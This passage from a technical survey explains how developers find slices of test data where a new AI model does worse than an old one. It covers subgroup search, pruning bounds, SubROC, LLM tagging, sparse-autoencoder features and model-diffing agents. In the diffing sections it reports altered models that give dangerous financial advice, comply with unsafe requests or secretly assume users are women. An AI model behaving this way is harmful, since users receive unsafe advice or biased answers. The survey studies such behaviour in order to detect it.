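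The size factor causes this problem because it favours large slices among those that got worse but small ones among those that improved. A wider beam makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Beam search often works well. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) found that beam search came close to the best possible quality, and that it ran much faster and overfitted less than an exhaustive search. However, beam search must score every individual condition before combining any. *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) found that this made it impractical on one data set with very many attributes.

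### Skipping slices without missing the best one

An exhaustive search can also skip scoring most slices if an *optimistic estimate* proves that they are not good enough. This estimate is an upper bound on the quality of every narrower slice inside a given one.

For two models with right-or-wrong grading, the bound is easy to derive. With a size exponent of 1 and no tolerance, a slice's quality is its negative flips minus its positive flips, divided by *N*, the number of items in the whole test. A narrower slice contains only items from the broader one, so it can't have more negative flips. At best, it keeps all of them and has no positive flips. Therefore:

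quality of any narrower slice ≤ negative flips in the broader slice / *N*

Suppose the search has already found the legal questions in Portuguese, with a quality of 0.004. It then reaches another slice with 30 negative flips. The slices inside it can score at most 30 / 10,000, or 0.003, so the algorithm can skip them all. If the developer wants the best 20 slices, the algorithm compares this upper bound with the twentieth-best quality found so far.

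Grosskreutz and colleagues call an optimistic estimate *tight* if some subset of the slice's items reaches it, even if no description selects exactly that subset. The bound above is tight because the 30 negative flips alone would have a quality of exactly 0.003. Grosskreutz and colleagues used the same reasoning for searches with a single yes-or-no target, where an earlier bound assumed that every item in the slice could be a target case. They counted the actual target cases instead, and their tighter bounds made searches up to ten times faster.

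In the customer-assistant test, if every attribute value were equally common and negative flips were equally frequent everywhere, a slice with two conditions would contain 24 negative flips and have a bound of 0.0024. Once the search had found a slice scoring 0.004, it could skip all 142,500 slices with three conditions. Real flips are less evenly distributed, so the search would have to examine some of those slices.

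The saving also depends on the quality measure. The table gives the bound for a slice of 400 items with 30 negative flips, 30 positive flips and 340 unchanged items.

| Quality measure | Bound | Quality of legal questions in Portuguese | Can the search skip narrower slices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against zero, exponent 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | Yes |
| The same, with a one-point tolerance | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | Yes |
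| Against the average, exponent 1 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 | Yes |
| Against zero, exponent 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.020 | No |
| The same, with at least 100 items per slice | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |

When slices are compared with the average gain of three points, the bound also has to count the unchanged items, because they did worse than average. This follows from a rule in *Efficiently Discovering Locally Exceptional yet Globally Representative Subgroups* (2017), which keeps every item on the exceptional side of the average. With an exponent of 0.5, the search has to allow for a tiny slice containing only negative flips, which would score very highly. Setting a minimum size lowers the bound, but not enough in this case.

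The same approach works for ratings and other numerical scores. With an exponent of 1, the bound is the sum of all the drops in the slice, divided by *N*. *Fast Exhaustive Subgroup Discovery with Numerical Target Concepts* (2015) gives bounds for many other measures.

The search can also use the bound to choose which slice to extend next. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) describes a *best-first search*, which always extends the slice with the highest bound. This avoids the problem with the beam. The 2,000 legal questions contain about 150 negative flips, so their bound is 0.015, far above that of a slice with only 50 items.

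A developer who wants a faster search can accept a result guaranteed to reach, for example, 90% of the best possible quality. If the search has already found a slice of quality 0.004, it can then skip any slice with 44 or fewer negative flips, rather than 40 or fewer.

An exhaustive search finds the best slice that its descriptions can express. It can still miss a regression whose description needs a fourth condition, a different boundary between ranges, or the word "or". The best slice in the test may also rank first by chance.

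### Decision trees and gradient-based rules

A decision tree is faster because it never revises a split. If the first split is on length, the legal questions in Portuguese end up in different branches. The tree then has to find the regression separately in each branch, with fewer items, and may miss it.

Newer methods adjust a description gradually instead of choosing from a list. A condition such as "longer than 200 words" is normally true or false, so a small change to the limit often has no effect on the slice. *Soft rules* replace true and false with a number between 0 and 1. A prompt of 200 words might count as 0.5, and a much longer one as nearly 1. The quality then changes smoothly with the limit, so the algorithm can use gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to improve all the conditions at once.

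Xu, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Exceptional Subgroups by End-to-End Maximizing KL-divergence*, developed SyFlow, which learns soft rules by gradient descent. They argued that earlier methods needed numerical attributes to be divided into ranges in advance, became slow on large data sets and struggled to find varied results. DiffSub also learns soft rules. Gradient descent can settle on a good slice when a better one exists, and it provides no bound that would show how much better another slice could be.

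### Why result lists repeat themselves

A list of the best slices often contains many versions of the same finding. *SubROC* gives an example from the Adult census data. In its basic setting, a search for groups whose incomes a classifier ranked badly returned these five:

| Description | People |
|---|---|
| Married | 5,280 |
| Married, from the United States | 4,782 |
| Married, capital loss below $213 | 4,961 |
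| Married, white | 4,756 |
| Married, from the United States, white | 4,443 |

Any high-scoring slice can produce many variants with almost the same score, because adding conditions that remove few people barely changes it. These variants are particularly harmful in beam search, where they take places that other slices could fill. *EsmamDS* (2021) calls redundancy an inherent problem of beam search.

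One remedy is to score a narrower slice only on what it adds to the broader slices that contain it. *SubROC* subtracts the highest score among all the broader slices, which are those described by only some of the same conditions. *Difference-Based Estimates for Generalization-Aware Subgroup Discovery* provides optimistic estimates for this kind of scoring.

In the customer-assistant test, 250 of the 400 legal questions in Portuguese quote a contract. With an exponent of 1, this narrower slice scores 0.0002 less than the full 400, so it would drop off the list. With an exponent of 0.5, it scores 0.004 more and would stay, provided no other broader slice scored higher.

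This remedy can't remove duplicates if neither description contains the other. Another *SubROC* search of the Adult data listed the same 20 people twice, once by the name of their educational level and once by its number.

Other methods choose a diverse set of results. *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* (2023) describes several ways to do this within beam search. One drops a slice if it has the same quality as an earlier one and differs from it by at most one condition. Another limits how many descriptions can use the same attribute. The gradient-based method in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) learns rules one at a time, favouring slices that differ from those already found.

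A *rule list* prevents overlap entirely. The algorithm finds the best slice, removes its items, searches the rest and repeats, so the reader must read the rules in order. In an example from Proença and colleagues, the fourth rule for a data set of 101 animals is "gives no milk". It covers only eight animals, all reptiles or amphibians, because earlier rules removed the invertebrates, fish and birds. In a list of regressions, "long questions" in second place would mean long questions that the first rule does not cover. Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, so Proença and colleagues use beam search to add one rule at a time.

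### SubROC: how it scores slices

*SubROC* combines most of these techniques in one open-source system. It searches for slices where a single yes-or-no classifier does unusually badly, rather than comparing model versions. Pruning, size weighting and duplicates raise the same issues in both kinds of search.

The classifier gives each item a number, and *SubROC* can measure how well those numbers rank the items in three ways:

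- The *average ranking loss* is the SCaPE measure. It counts how many "no" items rank above each "yes" item.
- *ROC AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item ranks above a randomly chosen "no" item.
- *PR AUC* summarises two quantities at every possible cut-off: the share of items above the cut-off that are truly "yes", and the share of all "yes" items that are above it.

For the two AUC measures, the basic score is the overall value minus the slice's value. *SubROC* can multiply it by two weights:

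weighted score = *n*^α × *b*^β × basic score

Here *n* is the number of items in the slice, and *b* is the size of the smaller class divided by the size of the larger one. The second weight lowers the score of slices whose items are almost all "yes" or almost all "no", where a few items can decide the result.

### When pruning helps and when it slows the search

The researchers derived a tight optimistic estimate for each measure, then timed searches for descriptions of up to four conditions, with and without pruning. In the table, "weights" is the value of both α and β.

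| Measure and weights | Data set | Time without pruning | Time with pruning | Speedup | Slices still scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss, 0 | Credit | 75 minutes | 8 seconds | 539 | 0.04% |
| ROC AUC, 0 | Census | 20.5 hours | 12 minutes | 101 | 1.0% |
| PR AUC, 1 | Credit | 79 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 23 | 1.2% |
| ROC AUC, 1 | Adult | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | 8.4 | 4.8% |
| ROC AUC, 0.1 | Adult | 16 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.8 | 96% |
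| PR AUC, 0.1 | Approval | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.4 | 84% |

Pruning slowed the last two searches because calculating the bounds took longer than scoring the few slices they ruled out would have taken. The paper links slowdowns to its smallest data sets, but Adult has nearly 49,000 rows.

ROC AUC is difficult to prune because a single "no" item ranked above a single "yes" item forms a subset with an AUC of zero. Almost every slice contains such a pair, so almost every slice gets the highest possible bound. Without weights, pruning can only begin once the list is full of slices with an AUC of zero. This probably explains the 101-fold speedup on Census and the lack of speedup on Adult, where only two of the top five slices had an AUC of zero. With full weights, the size of the smaller class also limits the bound, so the algorithm can skip slices with few items in one class.

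A search on score differences should benefit more consistently, because its bound requires only the number of negative flips, which the algorithm already counts to calculate the quality.

### How weighting changed the results

Without weighting, the top result for ROC AUC on the Adult data was a group of 20 people in their early thirties who had a vocational associate degree and did not live in a family. The classifier's AUC for them was zero, but only one of the 20 was a "no" case, so the result depended entirely on how the classifier ranked that person.

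With both weights set to 1 and slices credited only for improvements over broader ones, the 5,280 married people ranked first. The AUC for this group was 0.75, compared with 0.83 overall. Husbands, people working at least 55 hours a week, and wives came next.

*SubROC* then tests each slice on separate data. It compares the slice with 1,000 random sets of items of the same size and class balance, and adjusts the results for the number of slices tested. The table compares the ROC AUC results from the basic search and the full system.

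| Data set | Average size of top five, basic | Average size of top five, full | Top 100 passing the test, basic | Top 100 passing the test, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25 | 6,753 | 11 | 99 |
| Adult | 27 | 6,492 | 14 | 77 |
| Bank | 22 | 311 | 0 | 22 |
| Credit | 24 | 1,506 | 0 | 38 |

The basic search mostly returned slices close to the minimum size of 20. Few passed the test, but the others weren't necessarily false, since a test on about 20 items can detect only very large effects. On four smaller data sets (690 to 8,124 rows), none of the ROC AUC slices from the full system passed.

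The full system did not reliably reduce overlap, measured as the number of items in both slices divided by the number in either. Across 11 comparisons of the top five results, the average overlap rose in seven and fell in four. Larger slices share more items, which may have offset the effect of penalising narrower versions. For instance, the slices for married people and husbands contain largely the same people.

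### Planting a slice to test the search

Nobody knows which slices a search should find in real data, so the researchers created a weak slice. They randomly chose a description that matched 54 people in the Adult data and reversed the classifier's ranking of them. The ROC AUC for this group fell from 0.90 to 0.10.

The full system with ROC AUC ranked the planted slice first under all three weightings tested. The basic search did not find it. With the average ranking loss or PR AUC, none of the top ten slices had an overlap of 0.1 or more with the planted slice.

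The ranking loss failed because it depends on slice size. The reported figures imply that the group contained 11 "no" cases, so its loss could not exceed 11, however badly the classifier ranked its cases. Larger slices can have losses in the hundreds. The paper also attributes the failure to the group having more "no" than "yes" cases, but the same figures imply 43 "yes" cases.

Strong size weighting could also keep a search that uses ROC AUC from finding such a slice. With both weights at 1, the planted slice would score about 10, compared with 334 for the married people in the other Adult search. The planted test therefore presumably used lower weights.

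Finding one planted slice is weak evidence of how often a search succeeds, and a complete reversal is much more severe than a typical regression. A developer comparing two models could learn more by choosing a random slice, changing, say, a tenth of the new model's correct answers in it to wrong ones, and running the search. Repeating this with slices of different sizes would show how large a regression must be for the search to usually find it.

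### The best slice at every minimum size

Yang and colleagues search for the most exceptional slice at each minimum size. They assume that the data consist of regions, which they call *atoms*, within which the target behaves uniformly. If a slice mixes two atoms that behave differently, removing the less exceptional one makes the rest more exceptional. Without a minimum size, the best slice is therefore a single atom.

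A minimum size may force the slice to include more than one atom. Yang and colleagues prove that there is always a best slice made of whole atoms plus part of at most one other. Suppose the new model loses ten points on the 400 legal questions in Portuguese and six points on 300 other questions that contain a pasted table. If a slice must have at least 600 items, the one with the largest average loss, 8.7 points, consists of all 400 legal questions and 200 of the others.

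A method that uses a single list of conditions generally can't describe such a slice, because the description needs an "or". Yang and colleagues conclude that most existing methods will therefore miss the best slice, even if they search every description available to them.

Their own algorithm uses a decision tree to estimate the atoms. It starts with all of them and adds or removes one at a time as long as the slice becomes more exceptional. It then tries including only part of one atom. In tests on 19 data sets at five minimum slice sizes, it gave the best result in 78 of 95 cases. The margin is partly due to the rules of the comparison, because competing methods scored zero when their slices were too small and the researchers did not adjust those methods' settings for each minimum size. But even at the lowest minimum, 50 items, their algorithm was best on 14 of the 19 data sets. It also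 usually improved the slices found by the other methods, including SyFlow.

None of the tests compared two AI models. The algorithm would need a different measure for that, because its Kullback–Leibler divergence, like DiffSub's measure, doesn't distinguish a fall in scores from a rise. The mean score difference would make the selection simpler, because the developer could add atoms from the largest loss to the smallest until the slice was large enough.

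The separate atoms are more useful than their combination for finding the cause of a regression. Legal questions in Portuguese and questions with pasted tables may have got worse for different reasons, and each atom has its own readable description. But those descriptions come from a decision tree, so a bad early split can divide one regression between several atoms.

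## Describing slices of free-text prompts and answers

The searches in the previous sections need a table of attributes, but a prompt to a language model is plain text. Software can count its words and usually detect its language. Recording whether a question concerns law or quotes a contract is harder because it requires reading the prompt. With thousands of prompts, developers usually have another AI model do this. That model can read the prompts, the answers or both, and this choice determines how the descriptions can be used.

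### Where a model got worse and how it changed

"Legal questions in Portuguese" describes inputs, and a lower expected score on them is a behavioural regression. "Shorter answers with more tables" describes a change in the answers, which may be an improvement, a fault or neither. It counts as a regression only if it lowers a score the developer uses.

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had a language model list differences between the answers of Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, such as a friendlier or more formal tone. These differences were enough to tell which model had written which answer 80% of the time, but they predicted which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

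VibeCheck can also miss differences that matter. Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. Two hundred annotators had already helped to list the main differences between them. VibeCheck found most of these, including tone and length, but missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts.

Descriptions of answers are still useful for choosing what to measure, such as restraint in giving advice. But the search needs descriptions of prompts, and there are several ways to make them.

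### Tags written by a language model

The most direct way is to have a language model tag each item, and to treat each tag as a yes-or-no column. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, did this for about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks:

1. GPT-4o solved each question step by step.
2. After each step, it named the skill it had used, at several levels of detail. Recognising a treble clef, for example, also counted as symbol identification, visual recognition and perception.
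3. The researchers merged tags that had nearly the same meaning.
4. They collected the questions that shared a tag into a slice.

Working through a solution can reveal skills that the question doesn't mention. But a model free to choose its own words rarely repeats them. GPT-4o wrote 690,000 tags, of which 128,000 were distinct, and only 278 of those covered at least 100 questions. Merging tags raised that number to 332. Without broader names and merging, most tags would be too rare for a search to use.

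The tags showed that new releases improve unevenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by nearly 50% over Claude 3 Opus on many legal skills, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than Gemini 1.0 Pro at understanding legal procedures.

To test whether such results carry over to other questions, Moayeri and colleagues used them to choose between three models. For each question, they picked the model that had done best on the relevant skills in all the other questions. This was up to 3.2% more accurate than using any one model throughout. They also found that a model's accuracy on each skill in image benchmarks correlated at 0.79 or more with its accuracy on that skill in a text-only benchmark. The first result is better evidence that skill results can be used to compare two models, because it depends on differences between models. The correlation could arise because some skills are hard for every model.

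### Clusters labelled afterwards

Another way is to group similar items first and name the groups later. This relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, combined embeddings with tags:

1. A language model wrote a short description of the capability that each test question requires.
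2. An embedding model turned each description into numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divided the questions into groups, divided each group again, and continued until every question stood alone.
4. Starting from the single questions, a language model summarised the descriptions in each group to produce a label for it.

The result is a tree whose branches run from broad capabilities to narrow ones. Zeng and colleagues then calculated a model's accuracy at every branching point. In a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of those on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

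To compare two versions, a developer could replace the accuracy at each point in the tree with the difference between the versions' scores. The tree depends only on the test questions, so it would stay the same from one release to the next. Like a decision tree, however, it can split the legal questions in Portuguese across several branches. The developer can avoid this by adding the tree's group labels to a table as columns, so that a search can combine "law" from the tree with "Portuguese" from a language detector.

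Clusters also depend on which similarities the embedding captures. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as shopping or travel times, even when the researchers asked for groups based on reasoning style. They got such groups only when they used features from a sparse autoencoder.

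### Features from sparse autoencoders

A language model internally represents each word or part of a word it reads as a long list of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to be active on texts with something in common, such as mentions of dogs.

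Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B. A language model had labelled 61,521 of them by comparing phrases that activate a feature with phrases that don't. To describe a text, the researchers ran it through Llama and noted which features became active anywhere in it. The texts can come from any model, including one whose internal workings are secret, because the method uses only Llama's activations.

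The reader checks a text for all the features in a single pass. Jiang and colleagues compared models' answers this way for between a half and an eighth of the cost of having a language model read and compare them. They also traced changes across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 general prompts. Each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and from GPT-4.1 on, the models offered personalised follow-ups.

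The researchers also looked for features of prompts that increasingly occurred together with features of answers. One such pair was role-play requests and objects described as if they were people. When the researchers tested this pair on 185 newly generated role-play prompts, GPT-5 almost always personified objects. Because this kind of result identifies both the inputs and the behaviour, a developer can check whether users rate the answers to those prompts lower.

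To search for regressions, the developer would run only the prompts through the reader and use the features as columns. The number of columns is a problem, because 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs. A minimum slice size removes the many features that are active on only a few prompts, and optimistic estimates let the search skip much of the rest.

### BehaviorBox

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find where one language model predicts text better than another. It compares the models on single words in existing documents instead of on prompts and answers. A model's score on a word is the probability it assigns to that word given the preceding text, so the score difference is the difference between the two models' probabilities.

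The method begins with a *performance-aware embedding*, which combines what a word means in context with how well each model predicted it:

**x** = (768 numbers from Longformer, *p*₁, *p*₂)

Longformer is a separate language model that represents a word in its context, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities from the two models under comparison. Two numbers would have little influence among 770, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up until they made up 70% of the total magnitude. The autoencoder then calculates:

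features = max(0, *W***x** + *b*)

reconstruction = *V* × features + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to bring the reconstruction close to **x**. The autoencoder has 3,000 features but can use only about 50 per word, so each feature has to capture a recurring combination of context and performance.

For each feature, the researchers collected up to 50 words that activated it most strongly. They kept the feature if the median difference in probability was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the words formed a coherent group and wrote a label. In a second round, it checked the label against the examples. The researchers corrected or discarded labels that still didn't fit.

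They applied this to about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers. The table gives some results for Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text on average, so lower is better.

| First and second model | Perplexity | First model better at | Second model better at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, Llama 13B | 9.9, 8.8 | Tabs in narrative text | Book titles, bibliographies, non-standard spelling |
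| Llama 7B, Llama 7B Chat | 9.9, 13.9 | Source details, archival formatting | Narrative style, web markup, conversational phrases |
| OLMo 7B, OLMo 7B DPO | 9.8, 12.8 | Particular names, words about influence | Set phrases such as "have a word with" |
| Llama 13B, OLMo 13B | 8.8, 8.8 | Quotation marks, tabs | Commas, semicolons, HTML in references |

The Chat and DPO models are versions that developers trained further for conversation. Llama 7B Chat predicted the documents much worse overall than Llama 7B, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two. The comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most features, although the models' averages were almost equal.

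These features are weaker evidence than slices from a search over attributes. The autoencoder takes both models' probabilities as input, so it can group words partly because one model did badly on them. Tjuatja and Neubig then measured the difference on the same words they had used to train the autoencoder. Fifty words out of 80 million also show little about how common the problem is.

The researchers also tested eight of their findings by having Llama 13B and OLMo 13B generate 500 texts each without a prompt, then checking whether each model produced more of the strings it had predicted better. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant. One of the other two concerned "morrow", as in the old spelling "to-morrow", which neither model produced. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts, Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did. The test supports the claim that the two models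 write differently, but it doesn't show that a model that produces more commas, for example, uses them better.

### Differences proposed from paired answers

A language model can also read both models' answers to the same prompts and propose differences directly. The proposals are easy to read, but a language model will often find a plausible pattern in a few examples. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore tested each proposal on new answers:

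1. They divided the prompts into groups with similar content, using existing categories or clusters of embeddings.
2. Both models answered every prompt.
3. For each group, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and wrote one description of how the models differed.
4. A second language model received the description and an answer to a different prompt from the same group. Without knowing which model had written the answer, it scored from 0 to 100 how well it matched the behaviour described for each model.
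5. The researchers kept the description if the scores separated the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The experiments compared three models with altered versions. One version had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, another had ten facts edited inside the network, and a third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

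| Change to the model | Personality and values prompts (135 descriptions) | Prompts about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is reassuring because the test rejected all 135 differences that the language model had proposed. Some of the descriptions that passed describe real faults. After the edits, which included a fact about the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into Albanian or Soviet politics. The version without Harry Potter more often left sentences about people incomplete or finished them with false statements, though the effect was mild.

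A description can pass without identifying the main change. In a separate experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the same procedure on prompts written for the other 35. The procedure produced a passing description for nearly every group of prompts, but one that matched the persona for only 65% of them. The rest of the descriptions were mostly of related, less specific traits. A description passes if it helps to tell the models apart, and a long one can do that even if parts of it are wrong.

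The grouping in the first step helps find regressions because it depends only on the prompts. A developer could calculate the score difference in each group and use the descriptions to understand what changed in the groups that got worse.

### Language models compared with autoencoders

*Model diffing* is the search for differences between two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods for it in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis. The second was a modified version of Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder method. Both used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

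The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each one, a language model judged which of the two answers fitted the hypothesis better, or whether it applied to neither. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

frequency = prompts where the hypothesis applies / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it points to the correct model / prompts where it applies

Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one measure, which Kempf and colleagues write as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Like weighted relative accuracy for slices, it weighs how common a difference is against how strong it is. It also has the same drawback, since a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

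Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. A hypothesis about a punctuation mark would score low on abstraction, and one about a style of reasoning would score high. Finally, the researchers recorded the *acceptance rate*, the share of hypotheses that the judge supported on the data used to generate them.

They tested three pairs of models. The first was Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume the user is a woman. The third was a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The table shows some hypotheses about the altered Qwen model and the Gemini preview.

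| Model | Hypothesis | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen | Presents harmful advice as a simple solution | Autoencoder | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Gemini | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | Autoencoder | 9.2% | 95.7% |
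| Gemini | Structures answers with headings and sections | Language model | 87.4% | 70.0% |

The perfect accuracy in the first row comes from only 17 of the 500 prompts. A direct count confirmed the change in Gemini's use of tables, from 0.7% of the stable version's answers to 13.9% of the preview's.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well, and that the language model's hypotheses are more abstract. For the two deliberately altered models, average accuracy was above 87% with either method. It was lowest for the two Gemini revisions, the only comparison of successive versions of a product, at 63.4% with the language model and 72.3% with the autoencoder. None of the listed Gemini hypotheses establishes a regression. For example, more tables in the answers would be a regression for a company whose software can't display them, but the method had no score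 that could have shown this.

Neither method detected that the altered Gemma model assumed its users were women, because the prompts rarely drew out this assumption. The researchers found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and even on those, fewer than 7% of answers from either the original or the altered model showed it. The judge was also unreliable on this question. Of two answers that recommended modest dress, "especially for women", it labelled only one as assuming a female user.

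### Diffing agents

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour, so a team at Google DeepMind built *diffing agents*, language models that write their own prompts as they investigate. An agent has ten turns, and in each it can request up to five answers per prompt from both models. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical, try to disprove its own ideas, and report no difference if the evidence is weak. A finding must include the change and the conditions in which it occurs.

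The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models, which produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Another model then chose the three most interesting. The table lists some of these, with a judgement of whether each change is for the worse.

| Old and new model | Change in the new model | Worse? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Uses a different algorithm for Fibonacci numbers | No |
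| 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Offers crisis helplines only if the prompt mentions self-harm | Depends on the aim |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash-Lite | Sometimes complies with requests that may be unsafe | Yes, if they are harmful |
| 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Meets exact limits on length | No, it is better |
| 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Makes every hero of certain short stories male, often "Elias Thorne" | Yes, for variety |

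Google DeepMind reports that the findings held up in spot checks, but these don't establish what share of all the findings were true, and the published findings were a selection. The team also had agents compare a model with itself, so any difference they reported had to be false. It describes the rate of these false reports as low. Pope and colleagues' counts are more informative about how many proposed descriptions hold up on new prompts, because they tested every one.

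The team then gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts. For example, one instruction was to reply in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent concluded that the model used French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is nearly right. But the agents were generally much better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When one model changed its indentation of Python code only for prompts that mentioned an animal, the agent noticed the indentation but not the animals. The team cautions that this pattern may depend on the conditions and behaviours it chose.

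Still, a slice needs the condition under which a change happens. A developer can learn what to measure from an agent's finding, but may have to search a larger set of prompts to find that condition. The developer can also use the larger set to estimate how common the change is, which isn't possible with prompts the agent chose itself.

On subtle changes such as indentation, agents with access to both models almost always did better than agents that saw only the altered one. But like Kempf and colleagues' methods, the agents failed to find the altered Gemma model's assumption about women. They reported other differences, including shorter answers, and several of these seemed true when the team checked them.

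### Why descriptions must use the input alone

A description that depends on the new model's answers can't pick out prompts before the model has answered them, and it can also make a regression appear where there is none. Suppose two models each have a 75% chance of answering any legal question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On the slice "questions on which the new model misstates the law", the new model's accuracy is zero by definition, while the old model's is about 75%. Accuracy appears to have fallen by about 75 points, although replacing one model with the other would change nothing on average. Defining the slice by the old model's mistakes would produce a false gain of the same size.

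The table compares what the different methods use.

| Method | Description uses | Can it sort a new prompt before the models answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues' tags | The question and GPT-4o's solution | Yes |
| EvalTree | The question | Yes |
| Autoencoder features of prompts | The prompt | Yes |
| Pope and colleagues' groups | The prompt | Yes |
| BehaviorBox | A word, its context and both models' probabilities | Only through the written label |
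| VibeCheck, Kempf and colleagues' hypotheses | Both models' answers | No |
| Diffing agents | The agent's prompts and both models' answers | Only if the agent finds the condition |

Using GPT-4o's solutions doesn't break the rule, because GPT-4o can also solve a new question before the models under test receive it. If GPT-4o is one of those models, a developer should use a different model for tagging.

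Outcomes can influence a description even if its wording mentions only inputs. In TextDiff, a method Zeng and colleagues used for comparison, a language model receives some questions that the tested model failed and some that it got right, and describes how they differ. The description may be "questions about probability", which anyone can apply to a new question. But the language model wrote it to fit particular failures, so some of the fit is due to chance, and the same failures can't confirm the description.

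EvalTree labels its groups before it uses the results. Zeng and colleagues simulated results for a model with ten known weaknesses, and for most list lengths EvalTree recovered them better than TextDiff did at its best. TextDiff also cost about 20 times as much when each method had to name 20 weaknesses. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the outcomes before labelling, but it does show that a method can find weak areas without doing so.

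### Checking the labels

Even a description based only on inputs can be too vague to define a slice. A second labeller, working from the written description alone, should put mostly the same items in it. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is important for small slices. Suppose two labellers each put 400 of the 10,000 customer-assistant questions in the slice, but have only 200 in common. They agree on 96% of all questions, because both leave out the same 9,400. Two labellers who each chose 400 questions at random would agree on 92.3%, so kappa is only 0.48.

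Such a disagreement can hide a regression. If the 200 shared questions lost ten points and the second labeller's other 200 gained 3.5 points, as the rest of the test did, the second slice would lose only about 3.2 points.

Agreement varies widely. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), two people sorted 61 programming failures into six categories, such as choosing the wrong function, with a kappa of 0.88. An automatic classifier matched each person on about 84% of labels. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled how AI agents failed at six tasks, with kappa ranging from 0.23 to 0.64. This range is favourable because it covers only failures that both models had identified and located in roughly the same place. Both examples concern labels for failures, and agreement on labels for prompts may be higher or lower. VibeCheck discards a description only if kappa is below 0.2,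 which would let through many slices with unclear boundaries.

A check on agreement can also miss questions that should have had a tag but didn't get it. Moayeri and colleagues gave three language models the tags for a question, mixed with an equal number of unrelated ones. The models accepted 94.1% of the real tags, and human reviewers of a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. This shows that the tags usually apply to the questions that have them, but not how many other questions should have had the same tag. Including those questions could change the slice's score. To find them, the second labeller also has to look at items outside the slice.

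Clusters need a further test because they are labelled only after their members have been grouped. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), people tried to spot an item that didn't belong in a group, which is easy only if the real members have something obvious in common. Jiang and colleagues tested the labels by giving a language model the descriptions of all the clusters and asking it to assign each text to one. With ordinary embeddings of the mathematics solutions, the model put 98% of the texts from the cluster about counting objects back in that cluster. For the cluster about time, distance and speed, the figure was only 42%. A developer who used that second label to collect new questions would be testing something quite different from the original cluster.

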